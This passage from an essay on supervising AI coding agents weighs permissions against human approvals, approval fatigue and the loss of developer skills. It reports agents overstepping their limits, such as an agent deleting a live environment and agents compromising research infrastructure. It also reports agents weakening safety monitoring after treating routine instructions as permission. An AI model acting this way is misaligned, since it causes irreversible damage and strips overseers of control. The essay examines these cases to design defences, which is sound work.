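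An instruction telling Kiro to keep the service running might have prevented this, but someone would have had to think of including it. Narrower access would have prevented it even if nobody had foreseen Kiro's plan. Requiring a second person's approval would also have prevented it, if that person had seen the word "delete" and understood what depended on the environment. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

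### What permissions and approvals can do

A permission works whether or not the agent knows why it exists, so permissions suit the kind of gap found in AM-Bench, where agents finished their work but broke nearly every rule the researchers had left unstated. Someone who restricts an agent to a test database doesn't need to list the ways it might damage the live one. In October 2026 ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had taken routine instructions as authorisation to weaken safety monitoring, which is a reason to prevent agents from changing the controls.

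Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its work correct. An agent allowed to edit only the billing program's export code can still wrongly choose commas as the separator. Permissions also can't express most of what a reviewer cares about, such as whether the agent used a file sensibly.

Restrictions on agents can also disrupt work. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran isolated environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. One kind of training fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. In August the company placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, and Astra's share of the computing in the affected work fell by another 59.2 per cent within a week. But researchers gave most of the spare capacity to other models,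 which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. A company that restricts its riskiest agent may therefore lose less work than it fears, though work on other models is not always a good substitute.

Approvals depend on somebody's attention, and agents use it up quickly. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. At that average, a researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking all of their agents' work would have about 2.6 hours to review each agent's eight. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but a person who has approved fifteen in a row may not read the sixteenth.

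It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data, sending files to a customer or changing somebody's access. Such a rule would have covered both incidents above. The list of irreversible actions is short and changes slowly, so a team can write it down far more easily than everything its agents should know. The rule would also cover the cancelled invoices if the company counted the first export to an auditor as irreversible, but it would not cover the retired library.

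### Do people who stop writing code stop understanding it?

Human approval of a code change is useful only if the reviewer can tell a good change from a bad one. Programmers have mostly learned to do this by writing and fixing code. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, some of the company's engineers worried that by relying on Claude they may lose the skills they need to supervise it.

The best experiment on this so far is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. They asked 52 developers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew, and gave half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest difference on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, though that difference could be due to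 chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Developers who handed the whole task over scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain ideas and then wrote the code themselves scored 65 per cent or more. Each group had only a handful of developers, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have done better anyway. The experiment also lasted little more than an hour and used a chat assistant, not an agent. It shows that people can finish a task without learning much from it, but not whether an engineer with ten years' experience forgets what she already knows.

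Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, calls the longer-term problem "cognitive debt". In a February 2026 essay she described a team of students who had built a product quickly and, by the seventh or eighth week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed untidy code, but when she talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey draws on Naur, and the story resembles his compiler case, except that the original team was still in place. It is one anecdote about beginners, and student teams had this problem long before AI.

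Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Markus Borg and colleagues studied 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and a second group then extended that code without AI. The second group took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the first group had used AI. But the assistants of that time left much more of the work to the developer than agents do now, and the study didn't test what the first group understood about its own code.

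People may also regain some of the lost understanding by asking agents. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also fell. Researchers presumably get answers faster now, and an agent that has just read the code may explain it better than a colleague who last read it months ago. But the laser builders Collins studied learned crucial things from conversations in which neither side knew beforehand what the other needed to hear. A researcher who asks an agent why an experiment crashed gets an answer, but is less likely than one who asks a colleague to hear that another team gave up the same approach last year.

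The loss would affect some kinds of judgement more than others. The head of finance has never read the billing program, so she could decide about cancelled invoices just as well if agents wrote all of it. But the developer who remembers the retired library knows about it because she once used it, saw a customer's name come out garbled and spent an afternoon finding out why. If an agent had found the same fault, it might have fixed it in a few minutes and mentioned it in a report that nobody opened, and the team would have had no one to ask.
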